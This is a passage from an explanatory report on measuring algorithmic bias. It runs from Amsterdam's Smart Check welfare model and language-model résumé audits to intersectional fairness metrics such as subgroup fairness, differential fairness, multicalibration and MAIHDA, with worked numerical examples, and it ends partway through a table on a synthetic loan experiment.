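| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
| First version of the model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before live use | Nearly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in live use | Dutch | Women |

In live use, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had, without being noticeably better at finding the right ones. By contrast, the city reports on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

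Lighthouse Reports' explanation for the extra investigations is that the model's cutoff was probably too low for ordinary applicants. More than half the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports could not explain why the bias changed direction. Reweighting changes what a model learns from old cases, but new applicants may not resemble those cases.

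Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the rate for women would be 22% higher, as in the pilot. But the gap of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, too large to rule out chance. This may explain why the journalists saw a reversed bias while the city considered the result inconclusive.

The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migrants as a whole could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. The published results cannot confirm this because they cover only one characteristic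 at a time.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and its staff could not be certain that the model met this requirement. Several wanted another year of testing. The city estimated that the project had cost around €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was defensible, since each error could send an investigator to an innocent person's home. But the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that returning to them was also a decision, and that de Zwart's warning about layered biases applies to caseworkers too. The project did at least reveal a previously unmeasured bias in the manual process.

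A committee of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check from the start. In March 2022 it wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped age and several other variables in response, but did not reconsider the project. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied, a question about the system's purpose that reweighting could not settle.

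### Random checks as an alternative

In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism called on the government to stop its current use of data-driven profiling. Sennay Ghebreab, who helped lead the inquiry, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026) that agencies could instead check everyone or people at random.

Unlike reweighting, random checks equalize error rates across groups without anyone having to list the groups in advance. If a city investigates a random 10% of applicants, then over time it will investigate 10% of the blameless people and miss 90% of the cases worth investigating in every group, including migrant women in any postcode. The share of investigations that find something will still vary wherever base rates do, so the conflict between fairness metrics remains. Random checks also don't prevent an investigator from judging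 the selected people unequally.

Ghebreab says that research has found random sampling to be at least as effective as profiling. That cannot be true of every model, because one that predicted errors well would find more of them per check than random sampling would. But the commission would require the agency to show that a profiling system works and does not discriminate before using it, a standard that Smart Check's live results would not have met.

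### Résumé screening by language models

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on huge amounts of text. They then train the models further in how to respond, partly to reduce prejudice. Outsiders usually cannot see what this further training changed, so they test the finished models with résumé experiments.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their names sounded Black or white. The models had to answer yes or no to offering a telephone interview.

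| Model | Race gap in callbacks | Gender gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 points in favour of white names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Later models (2024–2026) | From none to 3.0 points in favour of Black names | From none to 5.8 points in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | No significant gap | No significant gap |

The result for GPT-5.4-mini suggests that developers can remove a measured gap, while the other results suggest they can overcorrect. Gao and colleagues think the further training probably caused the changes, but they compared only finished models and could not test this directly. They consider a gap in either direction unfair. The issue also has practical importance for employers. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software almost all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims that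 it discriminates by race, sex and age.

Gao and colleagues created candidates of each race and gender but reported the gaps for race and gender separately. Invented callback rates show what this could hide:

| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 51% | 50% | 50.5% |
| Black-sounding names | 54% | 49% | 51.5% |
| Average | 52.5% | 49.5% | |

An auditor who saw only the averages in the invented table would report a one-point advantage for Black applicants, although Black men have the lowest rate. A developer who corrected only that gap would lower the scores of Black applicants in general, including the men. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a large experiment by An and colleagues, in which several language models gave higher scores to women's names but lower scores to Black men's names when qualifications were comparable.

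Other audits differ on which groups models favour. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one in which models gave Black women the least favourable advice, and another, with 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared six combinations of race and gender with résumés that had no name, and found no consistent direction of bias, with results varying by platform, résumé and group. The title of *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) states a finding that also involves education, so an audit of race and gender alone would miss it.

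Some of this disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Vohra and Ravikiran registered their plans in advance and compared applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they allowed for the number of tests. Whether they asked a model to rate applicants or rank them mattered about as much as the applicants' race or gender. An audit that uses one model and one style of question is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

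Audits also depend on which groups researchers think to include. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses names from eight groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women) and treats the labels as signals, not facts about real people. Those categories suit the United States, but an Indian employer would also need to know about caste. *Can AI Judge You?* cites one study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another that changed the names in Indian interview transcripts and found no significant effect.

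Deleting names from résumés has the same weakness as subtracting a gender direction. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that nine models could detect demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names, and that models can make racist decisions based on dialect alone. Deleting names prevents a model from reacting to the name itself, but the model can still respond to a women's college or a turn of phrase.

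### When treating groups identically is a mistake

The résumé audits count any difference in treatment as bias, which makes sense when the candidates are otherwise identical. In other settings, a model has to recognise a difference between groups to answer correctly. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American military draft, which applies to men and not to women. A model that has learned to always treat men and women the same would answer questions about the draft incorrectly.

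Wang and colleagues wrote about 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested ten models. Some questions are descriptive and have a factual answer, such as one about the military draft. Others are normative and depend on values. For example, calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because of the stereotype behind the insult. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models do worse on such questions. A developer who measured only equal treatment could record an improvement while the model got worse at recognising who was likely to be harmed.

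*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation, suggesting that models often have information about the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment as a shortcut because they have to identify the differences and decide what follows from them at the same time. Its remedy is to have the model first list the differences that matter in the situation, then make a decision. Across four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision straight away.

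A model's description of the draft can be checked against the facts, but facts cannot settle normative questions, such as how much extra weight an insult deserves because of the group it targets. The people who write the benchmark have to supply the right answers to those questions, so a higher score on that part of the benchmark means that the model agrees with these people more often.

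## Fairness metrics for intersecting groups

The best-known evidence that single-axis checks can hide a badly treated subgroup comes from software that guesses people's gender from photographs.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photographs contained few dark-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark, so the researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries where women hold many of the seats. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves.

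| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The paper defines these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value. But the Microsoft and IBM figures for the four subgroups, weighted by subgroup size, add up to the overall rates, so they appear to be the share of each subgroup that the software misclassified.

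A customer who knew only that Microsoft's software was right 94% of the time might have assumed that it worked for everybody. If the software had been checked separately by gender and by skin tone, the highest error rate found would have been 12.9%, but the rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8%.

Photo quality could have caused some of the difference, because the African portraits tended to have lower resolution. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were as sharp as the European ones and covered a wide range of skin tones. On these portraits, Microsoft's software made errors only on darker-skinned women. But only about 27 of them showed lighter-skinned women, too few to make the comparison certain. Software with a 10% error rate would classify all 27 correctly about 6% of the time.

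The worst-treated subgroup can vary from case to case. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, examined a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. Among those who passed, it had wrongly predicted failure for a smaller share of women (0.6%) than men (1.7%). But the rate was higher for Black women (3.9%) than for white men (1.5%), and it was highest for Black men (6.5%).

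Recent bias audits mostly ignore intersecting groups, according to *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026).

### Fairness gerrymandering

A system can even treat subgroups as unequally as possible while passing every single-axis check. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. With 100 people in each subgroup, the results are:

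| Accepted | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. A developer who requires equal rates by race and by gender could still produce the results in this table without intending to. When Kearns and colleagues applied standard methods to real data, they found similar but less extreme violations.

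An auditor can address this by checking subgroups as well, but cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. One such group would be "everyone the system got wrong", whose error rate is 100% by definition. Kearns and colleagues therefore have the auditor decide in advance which attributes may define a group, then check every group those attributes can form.

### Weighting each gap by the size of the group

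Their measure, subgroup fairness, requires that for every group g

|P(Ŷ=1) − P(Ŷ=1|g)| × P(g) ≤ γ,

where Ŷ=1 is a favourable decision, P(g) is the group's share of the population and γ is the largest score the auditor will tolerate. The first part is the gap between the group's acceptance rate and the overall rate. In a population of 10,000, these two groups get the same score:

| Group | Share of population | Gap | Score | Acceptances lost |
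|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1% | 50 points | 0.005 | 50 |
| 5,000 people | 50% | 1 point | 0.005 | 50 |

The score is the number of acceptances a group gained or lost compared with the overall rate, as a share of the whole population. Someone who cares only about how many people are affected might accept this measure, but each member of the smaller group is 50 times more likely to lose an acceptance.

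Kearns and colleagues weight each group's gap by the group's share of the population because an auditor cannot reliably estimate the gap for a small group. In a group of ten, one decision changes the acceptance rate by ten percentage points. Multiplying by the group's tiny share makes the score stable, because even a large error in the gap hardly affects it.

But a group can be a small share of the population and still provide plenty of evidence. In 1974, General Motors laid off about a quarter of its St. Louis workforce and nearly all of the plant's 155 Black women. The gap between those rates was about 74 percentage points, but these women made up only 1.8% of the workforce, so multiplying the gap by their share gives a score of about 0.013. An auditor who had set γ at 0.02 would have passed the layoffs, even though chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

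### Comparing every pair of subgroups

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that size weighting discounts minorities, the people whom intersectional analysis most aims to protect. Their alternative, differential fairness, compares subgroups directly. For any two subgroups i and j, and for every possible decision y, it requires

e<sup>−ε</sup> ≤ P(Ŷ=y|i) / P(Ŷ=y|j) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup>.

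If ε is zero, all subgroups must have the same rate. If it is 0.22, no subgroup's rate may be less than 80% of another's, which matches the four-fifths rule in American hiring.

In one of their examples, a system accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The smallest ε that allows this is the natural logarithm of 80/10, or 2.08, however small the minority is.

| Minority's share of population | Subgroup fairness score | Differential fairness (ε) |
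|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.175 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.063 | 2.08 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 2.08 |

Protecting the smallest subgroups also protects the larger groups they belong to. The acceptance rate for all women is an average of the rates for Black women, white women and other subgroups of women, so the gap between women and men cannot be larger than the gap between the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates.

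Applying the limit to every decision matters too. Ghosh and colleagues also use a ratio, dividing the lowest subgroup rate by the highest. For the bar exam model's false negative rates, this ratio is 0.04, which looks terrible. But the model correctly identified 93.5% of the Black men who passed and 99.8% of the Asian women who passed, the best-treated subgroup, which gives a ratio of 0.94. An auditor who could pick either ratio could reach either conclusion about the same model, but one who had to apply the limit to both would have to report the worse result.

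Foulds and colleagues defend equal rates by assuming that people's potential differs little between groups, so large differences in recorded merit mostly reflect unequal treatment. This applies the "we're all equal" assumption to intersecting groups, and anyone who rejects it can also reject the metric.

Differential fairness is also unreliable for very small groups. Suppose a system accepts half of a large group but none of the five people in a small one. The ratio of their acceptance rates is then infinite, though the five rejections could easily be due to chance. Foulds and colleagues can avoid this by adding a few imaginary cases to each group before calculating the rates. With one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection, the small group's rate becomes 1/7 and ε is 1.25. With a tenth of each instead, ε is 3.26. Němeček and colleagues warn that when there are many attributes,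 this adjustment largely determines the result.

### Accurate scores for overlapping groups

Multicalibration applies the same idea to risk scores instead of decisions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require scores to be calibrated within a large collection of overlapping groups, so that about 30% of the people in each group who score 30% have the predicted outcome. For every group g in the collection and every score v,

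|v − P(Y=1 | score = v, g)| ≤ α,

where Y=1 means that the outcome occurs and α is the permitted error.

Suppose 1,000 people in a poor neighbourhood apply for loans. The 200 with steady jobs would repay 90% of the time and the other 800 would repay 15% of the time, so the overall repayment rate is 30%. A model that gave everyone a score of 30% would be calibrated for the neighbourhood, but the lender would probably refuse the 200 applicants with steady jobs. If people who live in this neighbourhood and have steady jobs are one of the groups in the collection, a multicalibrated model has to give them a score close to 90%.

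Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can correct any existing model in this way without making its predictions less accurate overall. They prefer this to equalising error rates, which they think can mislead when outcomes depend partly on chance. If forecasters correctly predict an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and a 20% chance in another, they will have given the rainier city's dry days a higher chance of rain than the other city's. The rainier city's mayor may see this as unfair, but nobody could have known which days would stay dry.

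Multicalibration is a strong guarantee against a model that neglects some groups, and a developer can give it without deciding that groups ought to have equal outcomes. But it covers only groups above a minimum size, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say they target bias introduced during learning, not bias already in the data. If police catch one group's offenders twice as often as another's, a multicalibrated model trained on arrest records will reproduce that disparity in its predictions.

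### How quickly the data run out

All three measures need enough people in each group. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 10,000 people has fewer than ten per combination on average. Many combinations will have fewer still. If three unrelated characteristics each occur in 10% of people, about ten people in 10,000 will have all three.

A realistic list of attributes can produce thousands of subgroups. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592, before including age, for a European audit that covers nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities or localities, three gender categories and three yes-or-no attributes.

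*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how bad a small group's results must be before an auditor can rule out chance at the usual 5% level. For a group of ten people, this threshold depends on how many people the system rejects overall.

| Overall rejection rate | Rejections needed in a group of ten |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 9 |
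| 90% | Even 10 would not be enough |

An employer that rejects 90% of all applicants would reject all ten applicants from a particular group about 35% of the time by chance. The group would need at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the result became statistically significant. Many employers get far more applicants than they can hire, so an employer could spend years rejecting every disabled Black woman who applied before a significance test detected anything.

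Ferrara and colleagues use a standard test for large groups. For small groups, they use a Bayesian test, which combines the data with a starting assumption. This approach prevents false alarms, but it cannot make up for the lack of data on small groups.

### Testing whether every group gets enough

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that many proposed metrics go wrong morally as well as statistically. They set out three requirements:

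- Minimal justice: a metric should not set a lower standard for some groups, especially disadvantaged ones.
- Consistent conceptualisation: a metric should express one idea of fairness throughout. A metric that claims to measure equality but allows severe discrimination against a few people does not.
- Incentive compatibility: nobody should be able to improve a score by collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

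In their view, size weighting probably fails the first. If γ is 0.01, a group making up less than 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 points would give it a score below the limit. Disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so an auditor who ignores the smallest groups may be ignoring the people who are worst off.

They think size weighting also fails the third. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The group's score is the accuracy gap times its share of the data, or 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If the developer collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the score becomes 0.14, and a model that had passed a limit of 0.05 now fails. A defender of size weighting could remove this reward for leaving people out by using the group's share of the real population instead of the dataset, but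 groups that really are small would still have less protection.

Himmelreich and colleagues suggest asking whether a system works well enough for every group, instead of equally well. If m is its accuracy for a group of n people, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

and compare it with a minimum standard, c. An "optimist" presumes that the system is fair, and changes this verdict only if the whole range for some group is below c. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the whole range for every group is above c. With c set at 70%, the two reach these verdicts on a single group:

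| Observed accuracy | People in group | Range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 59–100% | Fair | Not shown to be fair |
| 80% | 100 | 73–87% | Fair | Fair |
| 60% | 10 | 35–85% | Fair | Not shown to be fair |
| 60% | 100 | 52–68% | Unfair | Not shown to be fair |

The optimistic test passes the system for both groups of ten because there is too little evidence against it, which gives the developer a reason not to collect more. Under the pessimistic test, the developer has to collect more evidence for the system to pass. Neither test rewards levelling down, since making the system worse for one group can never help it pass.

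However, a sufficiency test can pass a classifier that is much less accurate for one group than for another. Microsoft's 2017 classifier was 79.2% accurate for about 270 darker-skinned women, which gives a range that starts just above 75%. It would pass even the pessimist's test at a standard of 75%, despite being 21 points less accurate for these women than for lighter-skinned men. The test doesn't measure that gap, so it will not satisfy someone who objects to the gap itself.

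The formula is also unreliable for tiny groups. If a group has one member and the system classifies that person correctly, the range runs from 100% to 100% and the group passes with apparent certainty. Himmelreich and colleagues describe their tests as illustrations that need further work, including an allowance for testing many groups at once.

They tried the tests on 18 standard datasets, training models on increasingly large samples of the subgroup that set the score. The scores generally rose as the samples grew, even under the optimist's test, so developers would have a reason to collect more data. This is evidence about incentives, but the experiment did not examine whether the tests identify discrimination correctly. Some of the most erratic results came from subgroups with only one or two members.

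### Separating gaps from noise, and finding the worst one

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a measure called significant excess, which counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. The auditor calculates a range of plausible values for the gap. The score is the distance from zero to the nearest end of that range, or zero if the range includes zero.

Suppose a system accepts 50% of people in general but 30% of a certain subgroup. The 20-point gap counts for more as the subgroup gets bigger:

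| People in subgroup | Plausible range for the gap | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 to 40 points | 0 points |
| 200 | 14 to 26 points | 14 points |
| 2,000 | 18 to 22 points | 18 points |

Developers can use a similar calculation during training, so that the model is not penalised for gaps that may be noise. On a small German credit dataset, where almost no gap was distinguishable from chance, this kept the model's prediction error at about 0.53. Penalising every gap raised it to 0.69, about the same as predicting a 50% chance for everybody. Across five datasets, the method predicted more accurately than the alternatives that also halved the measured unfairness, though the paper used its own measure of unfairness and the lead on the German data was tiny.

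Small groups still get less protection under this method, but for a better reason than under size weighting. Their score depends on how many of their members the auditor has data on, so collecting more data can reveal a real gap. Until then, as the paper acknowledges, a real disparity in a small subgroup may go uncounted, and training will do little to reduce it.

Němeček and colleagues try to make very large numbers of subgroups manageable. One of their census datasets covers 138,554 Californians and 12 protected attributes, which define about 56 million subgroups if partial combinations, such as women of any race, are counted. Kearns and colleagues had proved that no fast method is guaranteed to find the worst-treated subgroup in every case. Němeček and colleagues use an optimisation program that can rule out many subgroups at once, and while training fair models they never had to impose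 limits on more than 47. The program also found larger gaps than Kearns and colleagues' software, which suggests that an auditor using the older software could pass an unfair system.

The program can search for the subgroup with the largest value of

|P(g | accepted) − P(g | rejected)|,

the difference between its share of the accepted and its share of the rejected. In the gerrymandering example, Black women are 0% of those accepted and 50% of those rejected, so the difference is 0.5. An auditor can estimate this measure from much less data than most other ways of comparing the two sets of people. But Němeček and colleagues prove that it always equals the subgroup fairness score divided by a number that is the same for every group. It therefore picks out the same worst-treated subgroup, and a severe gap in a tiny group can still lose to a mild gap in a big one. They accept that neglecting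 small groups is a real shortcoming, but see value in checking every group that has enough data.

### Choosing the attributes and the thresholds

These tools let an auditor expose gerrymandering across a given list of attributes, search millions of subgroups for the largest gap and judge whether chance could explain it, but someone still has to choose the attributes. Buolamwini and Gebru's four subgroups averaged about 318 people. Using all six skin types would have produced 12 subgroups of about 106, and adding five age bands would have produced 60 of about 21. Each new attribute might reveal people whom the software served even worse, but it would also leave less evidence about each subgroup. An auditor could always add another attribute, and the data cannot show where to stop.

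Someone also has to choose the thresholds. An ε of 0.22 is based on an American hiring guideline and has no special meaning for a medical test. The minimum standard c depends on the system's use, since 75% accuracy might be tolerable in a photo-sorting app but disastrous in cancer screening.

Even the 5% significance level is a choice about whom to protect. An auditor who tests 1,024 subgroups at that level can expect up to 51 false alarms from a system that treats everyone alike. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the earlier example of an employer that rejects 90% of applicants, this would raise the size of the smallest group that could show a significant disadvantage from 35 people to 101. The correction spares employers many false accusations, but it leaves more small groups unable to prove a true one. The pessimist's test shifts the burden of proof to the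 developer, who must find more data or go without a certificate of fairness.

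## Whether subgroup metrics detect intersectional discrimination

Subgroup metrics measure gaps between groups such as Black women and white men. A large gap could come from racism and sexism added together, or from something that happens only to Black women. Crenshaw wrote in 1989 that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". To test that claim with numbers, a researcher first has to decide how large a gap racism and sexism would produce if their effects were added together.

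### Additive and non-additive discrimination

Crenshaw thought that only some harms to Black women exceed the sum of racism and sexism. Cole (2009), in *Intersectionality and research in psychology*, quotes a passage in which Crenshaw describes several patterns. Sometimes Black women's experiences resemble those of white women or Black men. Sometimes they suffer double discrimination, which is the additive effect of practices that hurt women and practices that hurt Black people. And sometimes people discriminate against them specifically as Black women, which is non-additive.

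Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, give *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* as a clear case of non-additive discrimination. The college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. David Parris, a gay lecturer, was over 60 when Ireland introduced civil partnerships in 2011. Younger gay colleagues could still qualify, and straight colleagues of his age had been free to marry in time. The European Union's Court of Justice rejected his claim in 2016. Much like the judge in *DeGraffenreid*, it reasoned that if the rule did not discriminate by age or by sexual orientation alone, it could not discriminate by the two together.

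Survey questions can hide non-additive discrimination before anyone analyses the answers. The psychologist Lisa Bowleg argued in 2008, drawing on research with Black lesbians, that many studies assume a Black lesbian's experience is "Black" plus "lesbian" plus "woman". *Methods of intersectional research* (Misra, Curington and Green, 2020) repeats her warning that the wording of questions can limit the answers. If a questionnaire asks a woman how often people have insulted her because of her race, her sex and her sexuality, she might report a single insult aimed at Black lesbians under all three headings, under one, or under none because no heading fits. When the researcher adds up her answers, that insult could add three, one or zero to her total, and the researcher cannot later calculate which of these happened. Asking her to describe the insult would avoid the problem, but the researcher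 would then have to interpret her description. Bowleg considers interpretation one of the most important tools in this kind of research.

### Why the scale matters

Statisticians usually express the claim as an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. Whether there is one can depend on how they combine the separate effects. Suppose an employer hires applicants at these rates:

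| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 30% |
| Black | 40% | 15% |

The employer hires 60% of white men. Its hiring rate is 20 points lower for Black men and 30 points lower for white women. If the effects of racism and sexism simply added up, it would hire 10% of Black women, but it hires 15%.

An analyst could compare ratios instead. The employer hires Black men at two-thirds of white men's 60% rate, and white women at half of it. Multiplying 60% by both ratios predicts a rate of 20% for Black women, so by this measure they do five points worse than predicted. Other common scales predict different rates.

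| Scale | Predicted hiring rate for Black women | Actual rate of 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Differences in hiring rates | 10% | 5 points better |
| Ratios of hiring rates | 20% | 5 points worse |
| Ratios of the odds of being hired | 16% | 1 point worse |
| Ratios of rejection rates | −5% | 20 points better |

The last row uses rejection rates, which are 40% for white men, 60% for Black men and 70% for white women. The same method that predicted a 20% hiring rate for Black women now predicts that the employer will reject 105% of them. So an analyst who prefers ratios still has to choose whether to count hires or rejections.

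More data would not settle the matter. The first two predictions differ by

(race gap among men × gender gap among white applicants) / white men's rate = (20 × 30) / 60 = 10 points.

This is zero only if one of the two gaps is zero. If Black men and white women both do worse than white men, there is always a range of rates for Black women (here 10% to 20%) that is better than expected from the two gaps combined on one scale and worse on the other.

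A group can also do "better than predicted" and still be treated badly. If the employer hired 30% of Black men and 20% of white women, the difference scale would predict a hiring rate of −10% for Black women. Even if the employer hired no Black women, their rate would be ten points above the prediction.

Some interactions appear on every scale. In the earlier example with invented callback rates, being a woman helped white applicants and hurt Black ones. Changing the scale can change the size of these effects but not their direction. When an effect has the same direction in both groups and differs only in size, the choice of scale needs a reason. Someone counting lost jobs might prefer differences, because they show how many people lose out.

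### Causal models of intersecting identities

Another possible reason is a theory of how the discrimination happens. Suppose a recruiter discards a third of Black applicants' files regardless of sex, and a manager then discards half of the remaining women's files regardless of race. These two filters would leave a hiring rate of 20% for Black women, so the actual 15% would suggest that they face some further disadvantage. The hiring rates cannot show that the employer uses two independent filters, but watching the recruiter and manager work could.

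Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally Interpreting Intersectionality Theory*, use causal diagrams to make this kind of claim testable. They respond to social scientists who find it hard to draw predictions from writing on intersectionality. The diagrams represent what happens to people because they belong to intersecting categories. In the hiring example, a researcher could use randomly assigned names to test whether being Black affects women's chances differently from men's. Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2020), in *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, apply a similar approach to algorithms that rank people, such as college applicants.

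A causal diagram makes the claim clearer but does not settle whether to measure the effect in percentage points or as a proportion. Being Black lowers men's chances by 20 points and women's by 15, so the effect in points is larger for men. The proportional effect is larger for women, whose chances fall by half, compared with a third for men.

The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva worry that treating intersectionality as a general hypothesis in any field, including causal modelling, can lead to a regress. If race changes the effect of gender, class may change the effect of race and gender together, disability may change the effect of all three, and so on. The regress is a good reason not to expect one test to confirm or refute intersectionality as a whole, but it is a weaker objection to testing a specific claim, such as whether a particular employer treats Black women differently from white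 women and Black men.

### MAIHDA

Health researchers often study many more than four groups. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) uses simulated data on the blood sugar of 33,000 people. Two sexes, three racial or ethnic groups and four levels each of education, income and age produce 384 combinations, called strata. An additive formula needs 13 numbers to predict the average for every stratum. Matching every average exactly would take another 371 interaction terms, many of them based on a handful of people.

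Their method, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), treats strata as settings that people share, much as education researchers treat schools. It has two main steps.

1. A first model measures how much of the variation between individuals lies between strata. If blood sugar has a variance of 9 between strata and 90 within them, the share is 9/99, or about 9%.
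2. A second model adds sex, race and the other factors separately. Any variation that remains between strata is the part that adding up their effects cannot explain.

The first step measures how much of the variation between individuals lies between strata, not how much comes from interaction between attributes. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, strata accounted for 23.2% of the individual differences in whether people had a regular provider. Age alone explained 48.4% of the variation between strata, and gender explained 5.0%. A high share can therefore come largely from one attribute, and someone still has to decide whether a difference between old and young people is unfair.

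MAIHDA avoids reading too much into small strata by moving their results towards what the model expects:

estimate = expected average + w × (observed average − expected average),

where w = variance between strata / (variance between strata + variance within strata / n), and n is the number of people in the stratum. In the second model, the expected average is the additive prediction and the variance between strata is whatever that prediction leaves unexplained. Suppose this variance is 9, the variance within strata is 90 and the additive prediction for a stratum is 40, but its members average 50. With 90 members, w is 0.9 and the estimate is 49. With ten members, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 45.

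In Evans and colleagues' simulated strata, the raw averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8, while the model's adjusted estimates ranged from 34.2 to 48.1. The adjustment prevents many false alarms, but in the second model it also treats small groups as fitting the additive pattern until there is enough evidence that they do not. If a small group suffers a distinctive form of discrimination, the estimate will understate how far the group departs from that pattern.

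The result depends on the scale here too. For a yes-or-no outcome such as diabetes, Evans and colleagues use a version of the model that adds effects on the log-odds scale. In the hiring example, adding effects on that scale gives a predicted rate of 16% for Black women, so the model would show almost no interaction.

According to *Understanding unequal ageing*, Lizotte and colleagues dispute what MAIHDA results can show about intersectional disadvantage, while Evans and colleagues consider these concerns unfounded. But Evans and colleagues also write that failing to find an interaction "neither proves nor disproves the existence of intersectional experiences", because intersectionality concerns what people go through and a regression measures the outcomes of those experiences.

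Suppose an employer hires 60% of white men, 50% of Black men, 50% of white women and 40% of Black women. The 20-point gap between white men and Black women is the sum of a 10-point race gap and a 10-point gender gap, so the rates show no interaction. But the employer might reject some Black women because of a stereotype it applies only to them, while sparing them another that it applies to white women, and the two effects could cancel out in the hiring rates.

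A sceptic could fairly reply that if failing to find an interaction does not count against intersectionality, finding one cannot count strongly in its favour. Evans and colleagues largely accept this by calling intersectionality a framework for asking questions rather than a testable theory. To show that employers hold a particular stereotype about Black women, researchers need evidence about the employers' reasons as well as their hiring rates.

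### A test with synthetic loans

Kanubala and Valera tested whether subgroup metrics can distinguish additive from non-additive discrimination. Real data would not show which kind was present, so they simulated loan decisions for white and Black men and women in roughly equal numbers. They defined the types of discrimination using three quantities: the average gap between men and women, the average gap between Black and white people, and the interaction on the difference scale. They created five datasets of 10,000 cases each. The coefficients below set how strongly gender, race and their product affect the loan decision.

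| Dataset | What the definition requires | Gender | Race | Gender × race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | No gaps and no interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
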